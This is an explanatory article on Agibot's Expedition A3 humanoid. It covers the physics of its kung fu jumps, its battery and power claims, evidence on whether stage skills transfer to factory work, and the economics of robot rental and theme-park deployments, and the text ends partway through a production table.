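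Doubling the height of a jump to 0.6 metres lengthens the flight to only 0.7 seconds, so a robot that needs to fit in another kick gains more from moving its legs faster. Landing with its knees more bent than they were at take-off can also add a few hundredths of a second.

In the "air strolls", which Agibot calls "aerial walking", the robot makes stepping movements during a jump. The steps don't keep it up, because its feet have nothing to push against, but they do affect how its body turns. When a leg swings forwards, the torso tips forwards too, as when a diver folds at the waist, and a robot that lands leaning too far forwards will fall. Swinging one leg forwards and the other backwards partly cancels this effect, so air walking may disturb the torso less than one big kick does.

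The robot also can't gain any spin after take-off. Its policy has to learn in training to take off with roughly the right amount of spin, since it can make only small corrections in the air. A spinning kick is easier to correct if the robot keeps a foot on the floor to push against.

### What a company video can establish

If the footage is genuine, it shows that an A3 did each move at least once. That is useful evidence about the hardware, because a robot with weak motors could not do a real jump, however the video was edited.

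Viewers can partly check the footage with the flight-time formula. At 30 frames per second, a jump that raises the robot's centre of mass by 0.3 metres should last about 15 frames. If the robot stayed in the air for 25 frames, the producers would have slowed the footage or used a wire. Nobody seems to have published such a measurement for the A3. Militarnyi mentions an AI-generated video of another company's humanoid, so outright fakes are also possible, but nothing suggests that the A3's video is fake.

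The video can't show how many attempts Agibot filmed, how often the robot fell or whether it needed repairs afterwards. A successful take also reveals little about whether the next attempt will succeed. In October 2026, Unitree released a video in which its new H2-X humanoid kicked in a car door and did a flip after jumping from a platform about 4 metres high. A day later, the robot fell during a live kung fu demonstration and lost part of a leg, as Global Times' *Unitree's newly unveiled humanoid robot stumbles at demo* (2026) reported. It fell after a side flip, a different move from the one in the video, so the fall doesn't show that the video was misleading.

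In a July 2026 company release, Agibot's president, Peng Zhihui, said the industry should stop judging robots by whether they "can complete an impressive demonstration once" and instead judge them by whether companies can manufacture, deliver and integrate them reliably. The kung fu video doesn't show whether Agibot can do that.

### A lighter body

The A3 weighs 55 kilograms, 8 to 14 kilograms less than the A2, although it is 4 centimetres taller. According to CnTechPost's *Agibot reveals technical details of new humanoid robot ahead of official launch* (2026), Agibot replaced the usual aluminium alloy with magnesium alloy, which is about a third lighter for the same volume. It used titanium alloy, which is heavier but stronger, in the places under the most stress. The robot also has flexible plastic parts.

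The A3 has 31 active degrees of freedom. RBTX's datasheet lists two in the neck, three in the waist, seven in each arm and six in each leg. The knees are the strongest joints, with a peak torque of 320 newton metres. Humanoid.Guide describes the joints as quasi-direct-drive, meaning that each motor drives its limb through a low-ratio gearbox. Low gearing lets the leg kick quickly and give a little on landing, but it multiplies the motor's torque less than high gearing would, so the motor has to be powerful.

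Agibot gives the robot's peak power as 12 kilowatts, or 0.218 kilowatts per kilogram. A simple jump needs much less. If the 55-kilogram robot straightens its legs over 0.3 metres and then rises another 0.3 metres, its legs do 55 × 9.81 × 0.6, or about 324 joules of work. With a steady push, this takes a quarter of a second, so the average power is about 1.3 kilowatts. The motors also waste some power as heat, and the robot needs more when it pushes off, turns and starts a kick at the same time.

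AGIBOT compares the power-to-weight ratio to that of "million-dollar supercars", but "dollar" may be a translation error. The Chinese phrase in 紫牛新闻's *聚焦WAIC｜全球首个！实现自主打乒乓球的全尺寸人形机器人远征A3亮相WAIC* (2026) refers to a supercar costing a million, without specifying a currency. A million yuan is roughly 140,000 dollars. At the A3's ratio, a 1.5-tonne car would have 327 kilowatts (about 440 horsepower), which fits a million-yuan car better than a million-dollar one.

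### Ten hours or six minutes

Agibot advertises a battery life of up to ten hours. The two battery packs hold 1,152 watt-hours in total, so the robot would have to average no more than about 115 watts to last that long, which is about 1 per cent of its 12-kilowatt peak power. At peak power, the battery would be empty in just under six minutes.

The ten-hour figure therefore can't describe continuous acrobatics. AGIBOT's store page says that endurance depends on workload, but doesn't define the workload behind the ten hours. According to AGIBOT's *Expedition A3 Ultra Overview*, the A3 Ultra, a later version with the same battery capacity, runs for eight hours when it spends equal time standing and walking. That works out to an average of 144 watts, so the A3's ten-hour figure is probably based on a similarly light workload.

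A kung fu routine would fall between the two extremes, because the robot uses its peak power only briefly. If a routine averaged 1 kilowatt, the battery would last about 70 minutes, long enough for most stage acts. Agibot says staff can change a battery in ten seconds without switching the robot off, so the number of spare batteries may matter more to a theatre than the ten-hour runtime.

### The standard A3 and the A3 Ultra

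The A3 went on sale in April 2026, according to datayuan, and Humanoid.Guide lists it at $45,000. The standard and developer versions have the same hardware, but the standard version comes with a package of entertainment skills, while the developer version lets buyers write their own software.

According to the store page, the capabilities in Agibot's demonstrations are "not enabled by default" and may need further programming and testing. The page doesn't specify whether this applies to the flying kicks.

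Humanoid.Guide writes that the standard A3 has no lidar or depth cameras, and that its hands are silicone shells that can't grip. The RBTX datasheet supports this, listing only two ordinary colour cameras and describing the hands as "demo hands". The degrees of freedom also add up to 31 without any in the fingers. Humanoid.Guide's own specifications give the hands 12, but that is probably a mistake or refers to optional hands. Each arm can carry 5 kilograms, though the datasheet's wording suggests the buyer has to fit a gripping tool first.

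The A3's missing features matter little for a fixed routine on a flat stage, but they matter a lot for other work because the robot can't pick things up and has no sensor that directly measures the distance to an obstacle. In July 2026, Agibot introduced the A3 Ultra, which adds most of the missing features and is designed for long shifts in public and commercial places.

| | A3 | A3 Ultra |
|---|---|---|
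| Height | 173 cm | 174 cm |
| Weight | 55 kg | 60 kg |
| Degrees of freedom | 31 | 51 |
| Hands | Cannot grip | 10 degrees of freedom each, up to 20 as an option |
| Depth cameras | None | Chest and pelvis |
| Lidar | No | Yes |
| Battery life | Up to 10 hours | 8 hours |

All 20 of the Ultra's extra degrees of freedom are in its hands. The chest camera films what the hands are doing, and the pelvis camera films the ground. The Ultra also has a more powerful Nvidia computer for AI models. Xinhua's *Humanoid robot navigates complex terrain on the fly* (2026) reported in November that the robot could climb stairs and squeeze sideways through narrow gaps, adjusting its movements as it went. The report is a caption to a short video, so it gives no success rate.

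At the end of July, Agibot released a three-part martial arts series in which an A3 fights the action stars Louis Fan and Zhang Lanxin. According to China.org.cn's *Robot humanoide chino se enfrenta a estrellas de las artes marciales* (2026), the robot also crosses "plum blossom" posts, a traditional training obstacle, and Agibot says it links perception to movement within milliseconds. Crossing the posts would be difficult for a standard A3, which has only two ordinary cameras, so the robot in the series may have had extra sensors or been given the positions of the posts in advance.

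The new moves in the series included consecutive Webster flips (forward somersaults from one leg) and a kick with a 450-degree turn in the air. If the robot rose 0.3 metres and did the whole turn after take-off, it would have to spin at about two and a half turns a second. Like the February video, the series is edited footage, and the list of moves comes from Agibot. The article's figure of 10,000 A3s built by March was Agibot's total for all models, and the A3 had not yet gone on sale.

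### In front of an audience

The A3 has also performed in public many times since its release. On 12 May 2026, it did martial arts moves at Agibot's partner conference in Hong Kong, according to KrASIA's *Agibot debuts Expedition A3 robot in Hong Kong*. The brief report doesn't mention whether the robot left the ground.

In August, 24 A3s danced Latin, hip-hop and cha-cha with 20 human dancers at the opening of the World Humanoid Robot Games. 紫牛新闻's *2026世界人形机器人运动会正式开幕，上演世界首个数量最多人机共舞* (2026) reports that the human dancers also judged the dance events at the Games, a possible conflict of interest because an A3 competed in ballroom dancing. An A3 also won the tai chi event, according to DoNews' *智元远征A3夺武术太极拳金牌，奖牌总数领跑*, an automatically generated brief based on Agibot's announcement. Tai chi is a good test of slow, controlled balance but involves hardly any time in the air.

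The A3 also played table tennis with visitors at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in July. Wang Chuang said that a robot has to get its movements right on stage and its judgement right at the table. 紫牛新闻 called stage performance "open-loop", meaning that the robot carries out a plan without adjusting it, but the robot does correct its balance as it performs. The A3 needed help to see the ball, at least when Agibot first announced that it could play table tennis in June. Gasgoo's *AgiBot Full-Size Humanoid Robot Yuanzheng A3 Achieves Autonomous Table Tennis* describes a special 20,000-hertz camera that isn't among the standard A3's listed equipment.

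There is some public evidence that the A3 can jump. The 110 A3s in Jinan jumped in front of the Guinness adjudicator, and Xinhua's *How a humanoid robot nails box jump* (2026) shows an A3 landing cleanly on a box, although it doesn't mention an audience. An A3 in costume imitated Michael Jackson's dance moves at an Agibot event in Shanghai shortly before that, according to Xinhua's *Humanoid robot channels Michael Jackson* (2026).

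The evidence for the flying kicks and air walking is weaker. 紫牛新闻 wrote in July that people already knew these moves from the A3's entertainment and commercial work, but it didn't name a specific show. None of the reports from Hong Kong, the Games or Jinan clearly describes a robot kicking repeatedly in mid-air, so the best evidence for that move is still Agibot's own footage.

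## Does skill on stage carry over to useful work?

Skill on stage could partly carry over to useful work. A factory doesn't need flying kicks, but it may well want the motors, battery and balance that make them possible. A fixed routine involves much less of some other skills that matter at work, such as finding a loose part in a bin and picking it up.

### What a routine tests

Kung fu is hard on a robot's body. Each kick speeds up a leg and then stops it, which heats the motors and strains the gears, and each landing sends a shock through the ankles. If a joint breaks in rehearsal, engineers can fix the design, and the improved joint will also last longer in a robot that carries boxes.

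In Global Times' *From the stage to the shop floor* (2026), Xi Yue, co-founder of the Beijing robot maker Robotera, made a similar argument about robot sports, saying that half marathons and robot games push manufacturers to improve their hardware and motion algorithms. Juha Röning, a professor at the University of Oulu in Finland, said that a half marathon "is not a work" but can prove that a robot's motors and batteries last.

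Xiong Youjun, chief executive of the Beijing Humanoid Robot Innovation Center, told the same newspaper that stage robots also collect data for improving products. Dance recordings are of little use for teaching robots manual tasks, but motor temperature records would help with almost any job.

Some contests put more force on a robot than dancing does. Tao and Zhang (2026), in *Robot 'double bill' turns Beijing into a proving ground for real-world machines*, report that the World Humanoid Robot Games added weightlifting, tug-of-war and long jump in August 2026. They write that engineers gain every extra kilogram or centimetre by redesigning and retesting joint motors and gearboxes.

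Manufacturing quality should carry over almost completely. A production line that can make 110 robots similar enough to dance together can also make 110 similar robots for a warehouse, where a customer wants to train one and copy its skills to the rest.

Balance carries over to jobs that need legs, although carrying a load changes the problem. If a 55-kilogram robot holds a 5-kilogram box 40 centimetres in front of its centre of mass, the combined centre of mass moves forwards by 5 × 0.4 / 60 metres, or about 3 centimetres, and the robot has to lean back to compensate. Dancing policies are often trained with altered weight distributions, so adjusting to the load is a fairly small step.

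### What a routine leaves out

A robot performing a fixed routine barely needs to see. At a rehearsal for the Games' opening ceremony, an engineer from the robot maker Noetix told Tao and Zhang that the company wanted "neat, coordinated movement with as few sensors as possible." Its 25 robots had a very small control module and inertial sensors, which measure tilt and acceleration. They were simpler and cheaper than robots with cameras and lidar, but would have been unable to locate objects such as parcels.

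Agibot made a similar choice with the standard Expedition A3, which has no depth cameras and cannot grip anything. Robots designed for the stage can therefore lack parts they would need for other work.

Some public events, such as sprints and table tennis, do test perception, because a robot can't succeed in them without it. According to Tao and Zhang, the Beijing centre's sprinting robots followed painted lane lines in 2025 but used localisation and mapping a year later.

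Dancing gives a robot little practice in grasping and force control. It can wave a fan with one firm grip, but a worker has to pick up objects of different shapes and adjust how hard to squeeze. A routine also gives the robot few problems to solve. A robot that drops its fan can keep dancing, whereas a factory robot that drops a part has to find it, check it for damage or call someone.

Useful work also lasts much longer than a show. A robot that works two eight-hour shifts a day for 250 days a year runs for 4,000 hours, about 4,000 times as long as Agibot Night. Some faults, such as a slowly fraying cable, might never appear in a one-hour performance.

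### Walking from Suzhou to Shanghai

Agibot tested a robot's endurance away from the stage three months before the gala. An A2 left Suzhou on the night of 10 November 2025 and reached the Bund, Shanghai's waterfront, early on 13 November. China Daily reported a certified distance of 106.286 kilometres, a Guinness World Record. The robot stayed switched on throughout because its batteries could be changed while it ran.

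If the trip took about 52 hours, the A2 averaged roughly 0.57 metres per second. At its listed speed of 0.8 metres per second, it would have needed about 37 hours. It probably lost the other 15 hours or so to traffic lights, battery changes or slower walking.

The route was much less uniform than a stage. The robot crossed asphalt, tiles, bridges, ramps and the raised paving that guides blind pedestrians, and it passed through narrow gaps and along crowded pavements. Two GPS units, lidar and infrared depth sensors helped it find its way, so the walk tested some perception as well as joints and batteries.

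Agibot senior vice-president Wang Chuang said it proved the maturity of the hardware, balance algorithms and endurance, and laid "a solid foundation for large-scale commercial deployment". The claim about hardware is reasonable for one robot over two days. But China Daily did not report how many people accompanied the robot, how often they helped or whether it ever fell, and a robot can keep going "without shutting down" while still receiving help.

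The walk is better evidence of endurance than the gala, which came later and so can't have contributed to the walk. The walk also involved almost no use of the hands, so it is weak evidence of how well the robots would do most factory jobs.

### Why hands are harder

In a September 2025 essay, Rodney Brooks made the fullest argument that dexterity is the real obstacle. He starts from how much people rely on touch. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported the argument again in Fortune on 25 February, two and a half weeks after Agibot Night.

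Brooks describes an experiment from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. A woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. After the researchers numbed her fingertips, she fumbled, failed to pick up a match that had fallen on the table, and took about four times as long, although she could still see the matches and feel the forces in her muscles. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors that respond to light pressure, with about 1,000 at the tip of each finger.

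Machine learning has been very successful with speech, images and text, but Brooks argues that engineers first prepared each kind of data in a form suited to the problem. Speech systems, for example, often split sound into frequency bands, using techniques from decades of work on telephones. People have no comparable tradition of recording, storing and replaying touch, and a video of someone lighting a match shows where the fingers went but not what they felt.

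Brooks also doubts that robots are learning the right thing. A policy turns the latest sensor readings into the next action, while a person seems to follow a plan and adjust it by touch. Someone looking for keys in a deep bag has a rough sequence in mind (reach in, feel around, grip, pull) and changes it when they touch a wallet instead. He concluded that profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity was more than ten years away.

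This helps explain why robots learned to dance first. A recording of a dance also leaves out the forces, but the robot can work them out in a simulator, because a hard floor is fairly easy to simulate. When several fingers touch a soft or slippery object at once, small errors in the simulated friction can change whether the object slips.

One commenter on Brooks's essay objected that a woman born without a sense of touch lives independently and has a job. Brooks replied that her dexterity was very different from other people's and well below what manual factory work requires. Another suggested that robots could use other sensors instead of touch. Brooks said he wasn't arguing against that, only against relying on ordinary cameras alone. His argument is therefore narrower than his title suggests, and a robot with good touch sensors would not refute it.

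Agibot is developing such sensors. Its OmniHand 3 Ultra-M, presented in July 2026, has camera-based touch sensors in the fingertips and an array of touch sensors in the palm. They can detect changes in contact, force and the position of an object. The company intends the hand partly for recording demonstrations, which could supply some of the data that Brooks considers missing. Agibot did not publish success rates for any task.

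Brooks also worries about walking robots falling. A robot twice as tall, with the same proportions and materials, weighs eight times as much, so its falls are far more dangerous. He advises people to stay at least 3 metres from a full-size walking robot. The A3 is 1.32 times as tall as the X2, and an X2 scaled up to that height would weigh about 2.3 times as much, or over 75 kilograms. The A3 weighs only 55, but it could still injure a worker if it fell on one. Keeping people at a safe distance is easier on a stage than in a factory.

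### Learned models for manipulation

The main reply to Brooks is that robots are getting better at using their hands anyway. Much of the progress comes from vision-language-action models (VLAs), which learn from many examples of tasks to turn camera images and an instruction into movements. Unlike a dance policy, a VLA can change its movements when an object is in a new place.

Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* gives results from July 2026 for Apollo, a humanoid made by the American company Apptronik. The robot succeeded in 92 per cent of attempts to unscrew a light bulb, 44 per cent of attempts to tie a rubbish bag and 36 per cent of attempts to screw a bulb in. Screwing a bulb in is harder than unscrewing one because the threads have to line up, which people do largely by feel.

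In the same tests, the robot picked up objects from a shelf 76.3 per cent of the time and from a table 68.4 per cent, but from the floor only 45.7 per cent. To reach the floor, a humanoid has to bend or crouch without tipping over. If poor balance caused some of the failures, the skills that robots practise for dancing could help. The robot could also have failed because it saw or gripped the object badly, and the percentages alone aren't enough to separate these causes.

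*Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced the next version on 10 November. DeepMind tested it on more than 200 tasks and reported success rates 30 to 100 per cent higher than the earlier baseline's, depending on the type of task, with movements 20 to 30 per cent faster. The table shows some of the individual results from 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026).

| Task | Earlier model | Gemini Robotics 2.5 |
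|---|---|---|
| Picking up pastries with tongs | 5% | 100% |
| Closing the lid of a toolbox | 0% | 93% |
| Taking a hanging cup down and putting it on a table | 29% | 75% |
| Untying a ribbon bow | 0% | 70% |
| Hanging up a cardigan | 0% | 62% |
| Sweeping rubbish into a dustpan | 0% | 52% |
| Folding trousers | 0% | 40% |

These are large improvements, though the comparison may exaggerate the progress since July. The earlier model scored 0 per cent on sweeping into a dustpan, but Gemini Robotics 2 had scored 32 per cent on a dustpan task in July, so the task, the model version or the robot must have differed.

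DeepMind also changed the model so that it adjusts the robot's actions during a task to avoid physical hazards. This raised the rate of safely completed tasks by 33 per cent near obstacles and 43 per cent near people. A fixed routine requires little of this kind of reaction to surroundings.

The results weaken Brooks's prediction but don't settle it. The robots' success rate at untying a bow rose from 0 to 70 per cent, so they clearly learned something about using their fingers. But they failed to fold trousers 60 per cent of the time, which leaves them far from replacing a person. Neither 智东西 nor Humanoid Guide reports how much the robots relied on touch. The results count more strongly against Brooks if the robots relied nearly entirely on cameras than if their hands had good touch sensors.

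### Sorting brackets at Mercedes-Benz

DeepMind, Apptronik and Mercedes-Benz also tried the new model on working production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026) reports that the newer Apollo 2 robots picked up loose metal brackets and sorted them into containers in an order that had to match the cars coming down the line. One AI model kept track of the whole job, while Gemini Robotics 2.5 controlled the arms and hands.

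The robots succeeded 96 per cent of the time, a good result with loose parts, which can lie at any angle and on top of one another. 智东西 reported that Jeff Cardenas, Apptronik's chief executive, said performance improved markedly after a few weeks of extra training and fell only slightly when the robots moved to the real line. That small drop may be as important as the success rate, because robots often do much worse outside the laboratory.

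DeepMind's work is still a proof of concept. According to 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), DeepMind did not disclose the number of trials, how long they took or the pace of the line. The number of trials affects how precisely the success rate can be estimated. If the robots succeeded in 24 out of 25 trials, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 80 to nearly 100 per cent, whereas 960 successes out of 1,000 would narrow the range to between about 95 and 97 per cent.

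Even a true rate of 96 per cent would be low for a factory. If the figure applies to each bracket and a car needs a kit of ten, the chance of getting all ten right would be 0.96 to the power of 10, or about 66 per cent. Someone would then have to correct about one kit in three. If the figure applies to a complete kit, someone would have to correct one in 25.

O'Shei (2026), in *Skill count hides the reliability gap in robotics*, argues that DeepMind's long list of skills obscures the reliability problem. A robot that misses the corner of a shirt can try again in a second, but one that drops a bracket can stop its station and hold up the line behind it. He thinks factory managers care less about whether a robot has hundreds of skills than about whether it can complete thousands of consecutive cycles at one station without a manual reset.

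He is right about most factories, but a robot with many skills could still be useful in a plant that often changes its products. If it can learn a new part in a few weeks, it might be worth having even if a purpose-built machine would be more reliable at any single job.

### Agibot's robots in a tablet factory

Agibot's G2 robots are more reliable, though their task is probably easier. They load and unload tablet computers on a quality-inspection line in Nanchang owned by the electronics manufacturer Longcheer, placing each tablet precisely and working with the testing equipment. Agibot said it took 36 hours to integrate the robots into the line, which handled about 3,000 units per shift.

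This appears to be the deployment that Agibot livestreamed over six days in June, reporting 64,828 tasks, more than 64 hours of work and a success rate of 99.99 per cent. If the line ran one shift a day, it handled about 18,000 tablets in six days, or one tablet for every three or four reported tasks. A task was therefore probably a single step, such as placing a tablet in a tester, rather than the whole inspection.

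Agibot reported downtime separately from the 99.99 per cent success rate. It put downtime losses below 4 per cent, or less than about two and a half hours over the 64 hours. The six failures would account for all of that time only if each one stopped the line for about 25 minutes. So if downtime was anywhere near the limit, Agibot probably didn't count some stoppages as failed tasks.

The failure rate per task was about 400 times lower than at Mercedes-Benz, but the jobs are too different for a direct comparison. Tablets are rigid and alike, and they probably arrive in much more predictable positions than brackets in a bin. The G2 also has wheels, so it doesn't have to balance. A tablet line is quite like a stage, because people have removed much of the variety that makes manipulation difficult.

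AGIBOT contrasted the factory work with "one-off motion demonstrations", saying the robots have to keep up with production, repeat tasks consistently and respond when objects move. That is a fair description of what work requires beyond a performance. But the company's July release didn't include the number of robots on the line or the speed of a human doing the same job, so it's hard to calculate how much labour the robots saved.

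### Parcels and orders

At the World Robot Conference in Beijing in August 2026, several companies tried to show that Chinese robots had moved beyond performing. UBTech, one of the country's oldest humanoid makers, said that a sorting system it had built with a logistics company was running at customers' sites in South Korea and Australia. Its vice-president, Jiao Jichao, told Global Times that manufacturers including Huawei and Foxconn had begun buying robots for their production lines that year.

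Robotera also works in logistics, and Xi said that more of its customers now want to calculate their return on investment. Sorting centres suit such calculations because they specify how quickly and accurately a machine has to work. Many of the centres in China also run after midnight, in noisy buildings without air conditioning, and people don't much like working in them.

Neither company told Global Times how many robots were at work, how often they succeeded or how fast they were compared with a person. Orders are some evidence that the robots are useful, since Huawei and Foxconn can test a robot before buying many more. But a first order may only be for a trial, so a repeat order after several months would be much stronger evidence.

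Other robots at the conference had jobs that involved little handling of objects. AiMOGA, a company backed by the carmaker Chery, said its traffic-police robots were on duty in 31 cities. They direct traffic in coordination with the signals and warn riders without helmets. A robot can do this work by looking, speaking and gesturing, so the work is closer to what the A2 did as a presenter at Agibot Night than to assembling a tablet.

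### Language models in control of a simulated humanoid

General-purpose language models can now control robots too. In November 2026, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis published *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, which tested such models on ten tasks with a simulated humanoid. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 test episodes.

This is the only work-related result here that an outside organisation measured. Its main weakness is that the robot was simulated, so nothing wore out or overheated. With 100 episodes, chance alone could move the score by about ten percentage points in either direction. Even so, a model not built specially for robots completed more than half of the episodes, which suggests that deciding what to do next is becoming less of an obstacle.

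### How much the stage contributed

Hardly any of this progress seems to have come from shows. DeepMind improved its model with demonstrations, simulated practice and analysis of failures. According to 智东西, another Google model turned pictures of real places into thousands of simulated exercises and analyzed videos of failed attempts to find out what had gone wrong. GPT-6.2 Astra is a general-purpose model. UBTech's small robots set dancing records a decade ago, but its sorting system doesn't necessarily use anything from them.

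The G2 is the most direct link between the gala and Agibot's factory work, but the influence probably went from factory to stage. It is an industrial robot that Agibot also used for a waltz, and its force control was useful in both settings. AGIBOT (2026) also described separate software platforms, LinkCraft for creating movements and Genie Studio for developing tasks.

At its partner conference in April, Agibot divided the industry's development into stages. The stage from 2022 to 2026 covers human-like movement and hardware stable enough for mass production. The next, from 2026 to 2030, covers robots that do real tasks with productivity approaching a human's. By this account, the skills shown at Agibot Night helped prepare the robot's body for work, but most of the skills needed for the work itself were still to come.

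The A3 is a better candidate for transfer. Agibot designed it for the stage, and five months later introduced the A3 Ultra, which is almost the same size and has gripping hands, lidar and depth cameras. If dancing revealed weak joints or batteries in the A3, the Ultra could benefit. Agibot does not seem to have published a list of such improvements, or any results from the Ultra doing paid work.

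Motion tracking could also help robots learn useful work indirectly. The same type of policy that follows a dance recording can follow a live operator, who might steer a humanoid through a job such as stocking a low shelf while the robot keeps its balance. Engineers could then use the recordings to train a VLA. However, researchers could develop these methods without putting on a show.

Google DeepMind (2026) gives a reason to expect more overlap in future. It notes that work in spaces designed for people involves reaching, bending and balancing in tight, cluttered places, while its earlier models controlled only a humanoid's upper body for tasks at a table. A robot that has to crouch and grip at the same time must handle balance and dexterity together.

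### Hours between interventions

The published results are hard to compare because each leaves out something important. In the table below, a dash means the reports give no figure.

| Robot and task | Number of robots | Success | Speed against a human | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G2, handling tablets in Nanchang | – | 99.99% of 64,828 tasks | – | Agibot |
| Apollo 2, sorting brackets for Mercedes-Benz | – | 96% | – | Google DeepMind and partners |
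| UBTech, sorting for a logistics company | – | – | – | – |
| Simulated humanoid, ten tasks | Simulated | 61 of 100 episodes | – | Artificial Analysis |
| A2, walking 106.286 km | 1 | Finished | Less than half a normal walking pace | Guinness World Records |

The most useful single measurement would be the number of hours a robot works on a paid task before a person has to step in:

hours between interventions = number of robots × hours worked / number of interventions

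Interventions should include help from a remote operator as well as help on site, such as picking up a dropped part. Otherwise, a company could improve its score by having staff help remotely instead. The task should be paid work because a paying customer sets the pace and has a reason to count the mistakes.

A robot's failure rate largely determines how many robots one attendant can look after. Suppose a robot picks one bracket a minute, fails once in 25 attempts and needs five minutes of help each time. One attendant can keep at most six of these robots going, since each works for 25 minutes and then stops for five. If each robot works at half a person's speed and is stopped for a sixth of the time, the six do the work of about two and a half people. With one failure in 10,000 attempts, the attendant could in principle look after about 2,000 robots, and the cost of the robots would matter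 far more than the cost of helping them.

If each of the roughly six failures in Agibot's 64 hours needed a person, and nothing else did, the whole line needed help about once every ten hours. With so few failures, the long-run average could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 29 hours between interventions. To show that robots can usually work for 1,000 hours without help, a company would need about 3,000 robot-hours without an intervention. Agibot could easily run that test with ten robots working around the clock for less than two weeks.

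Recording the cause of each intervention would also show how much stage experience can help. For example, a humanoid might need help ten times in 100 hours, twice because of a fall or an overheated joint and eight times because it dropped something or couldn't find it. If years of dancing had made its body perfectly reliable, it would still need help eight times, and the average gap between interventions would rise from 10 hours to only 12.5.

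## Is robot entertainment a lasting business?

A robot that drops too many parts to work in a factory can still earn money on stage, as long as people keep paying to see it. Agibot Night was also a chance for the company to impress investors and government officials, whose support may matter as much to a young company as bookings.

### Renting by the day

The show's most direct sales pitch came from its co-host, the rental platform Qingtianzu, which launched a rental offer during the programme at 999 yuan (about 147 dollars).

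A price like that helps attract customers, but robots are expensive. A humanoid that costs 300,000 yuan, roughly the price of an Expedition A3, would need about 300 days of bookings at 999 yuan a day to earn back its price. If transport and a technician cost 500 yuan a day, it would need about 600 days. Agibot introduced the A3 Ultra only five months after the A3, so a rental robot may look out of date before it has earned back its price.

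Customers who rent leave that problem to the rental company. The research firm iiMedia, cited in 每经网's *有公司一年七轮融资，机器人租赁火了！* (2026), says people rent because robots cost too much to buy and run, and soon go out of date. It estimates the Chinese rental market at about 1 billion yuan in 2025 and forecasts more than 10 billion for 2026.

That forecast looks high. At 999 yuan a day, it would take about 27,000 robots, rented out every day of the year, to bring in 10 billion yuan. Omdia counted roughly 13,000 humanoids shipped worldwide in 2025, and Xinhua's *IPO, athletic feats and mass deployment show China's robot momentum* (2026) gives about 19,100 for the first half of 2026. More than four in five of the robots in those two counts combined would have to be on hire in China every day. The forecast is more plausible if the average rent is much higher, since about 5,500 robots would be enough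 at 5,000 yuan a day. It may also include robot dogs.

Turnover can grow while rents fall, but only if bookings grow faster than turnover. If rents halved over the year, a tenfold rise in turnover would require twenty times as many rental days.

Agibot set up Qingtianzu with Feikuo Technology and other robotics companies. In May 2026 investors valued Qingtianzu at 7 billion yuan, seven times iiMedia's estimate for the Chinese robot rental market the year before. On 13 November Qingtianzu announced its seventh funding round of the year. Its early investors from show business included the actor Huang Xiaoming's investment firm and the talent agency Yuehua Entertainment, with plans for robots at concerts and large commercial shows. The November round included an investor linked to Mango, whose video service had carried Agibot Night.

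Even so, Qingtianzu is trying to depend less on one-off performances. At its partner event in September, two X2s worked as "managers for a day" in a Lindt chocolate shop, where they greeted customers, recommended products and handed out gifts. 紫牛新闻 contrasted this with the industry's habit of sending a robot to "do a dance". The article is promotional, but the services it lists still include boxing and stage shows, alongside security patrols, shop work and school visits. According to 财经网's *擎天租宣布完成数亿元战略融资交割* (2026), the company changed its description of its business in November from "robot rental" to "robot productivity services".

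Qingtianzu's revenue target would be hard to reach with cheap bookings. 第一财经's *擎天租发布“擎天星图”三年生态计划* (2026) gives a goal of 10 billion yuan in total over three years, or about 3.3 billion a year. At 999 yuan a day, that would take about 9,000 robots booked every day, nine times as many as the platform had at the start of 2026. Qingtianzu presumably expects most customers to pay for more expensive bookings.

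### Three hundred robots in a theme park

A theme park needs entertainment every day, which makes it a better customer than a company planning one party. In September 2026, Agibot and the tourism group Chimelong deployed more than 300 robots at Chimelong Spaceship, an indoor park in Zhuhai, southern China. According to blooloop's *China's Chimelong Spaceship integrates more than 300 robots across park* (2026), the robots perform martial arts, gymnastics and tai chi, play table tennis with visitors, give directions and welcome hotel guests.

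China Daily's *Embodied intelligence theme park opens in Hengqin cooperation zone* (2026) dates the opening to Thursday 24 September, while Global Times' *The world's first large-scale embodied AI theme park opens in Zhuhai* (2026) dates it to the Sunday before. The later date is more likely the start of regular service, since Le Fil Robotique's *AgiBot livre son 20 000e robot* (2026) also gives it. The robots were added to an existing park, so "theme park" slightly overstates what opened. They are spread across more than 100 places where visitors can meet them, with about three robots at each.

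This is the best evidence so far of steady demand for robot entertainers. Chimelong runs eight major theme parks and nine resort hotels, and the two companies plan to use robots in more of them. But 300 robots are 1.5 per cent of the 20,000 that Agibot had made by then, and many of the 300 are guides and receptionists as well as performers. The companies do not seem to have published what Chimelong paid, or whether it bought or leased the robots. Le Fil Robotique points out that Agibot gave no figures for how many of them are working at any one time or how much human operators control them.

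The first season will be the easiest, because the robots are new and the park can advertise them. A second large order after a year or two would be much stronger evidence of a lasting business, because by then the park would have seen how the robots affect its ticket sales and repair bills.

### The show on tour

Agibot has partly carried out its plan to tour the show, with the smaller versions in Guiyang in July and at a Malaysian resort in August. Neither shows that the production can fill a theatre for weeks.

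There is less evidence of the licensing business. Agibot said in February that some venues were interested, but none of them seems to have announced a purchase since. Two partners of Qingtianzu staged the Guiyang version, so it doesn't show whether a theatre with no connection to the company would pay.

A licensed gala also has to compete with Agibot's own LinkCraft software. By April 2026, more than 4,000 people had used LinkCraft to make over 50,000 works, and it had supported more than 50 large commercial events, according to 新智元's *Demo秀終結，機器人8小時不歇！* (2026). A shopping centre that can put together a ten-minute dance from ready-made routines may not want to pay to license an hour-long gala.

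### How much of the business is entertainment

The World of Chinese cited a report that most of the humanoids Agibot and Unitree sold in 2025 went into cultural and entertainment performances. Agibot does not seem to publish its sales by use, so the table uses its production figures as a rough guide. It compares the make-up of Agibot's first 5,000 robots with the total when it reached 10,000.

| Series | December 2025 | 28 March 2026 | Increase |
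|---|---|---|---|
| A (full-size humanoids) | 1,742 | 2,126 | 384 |
| X (half-size humanoids) | 1,846 | 5,008 | 3,162 |
| G (industrial, on wheels) | 1,412 | 2,909 | 1,497 |

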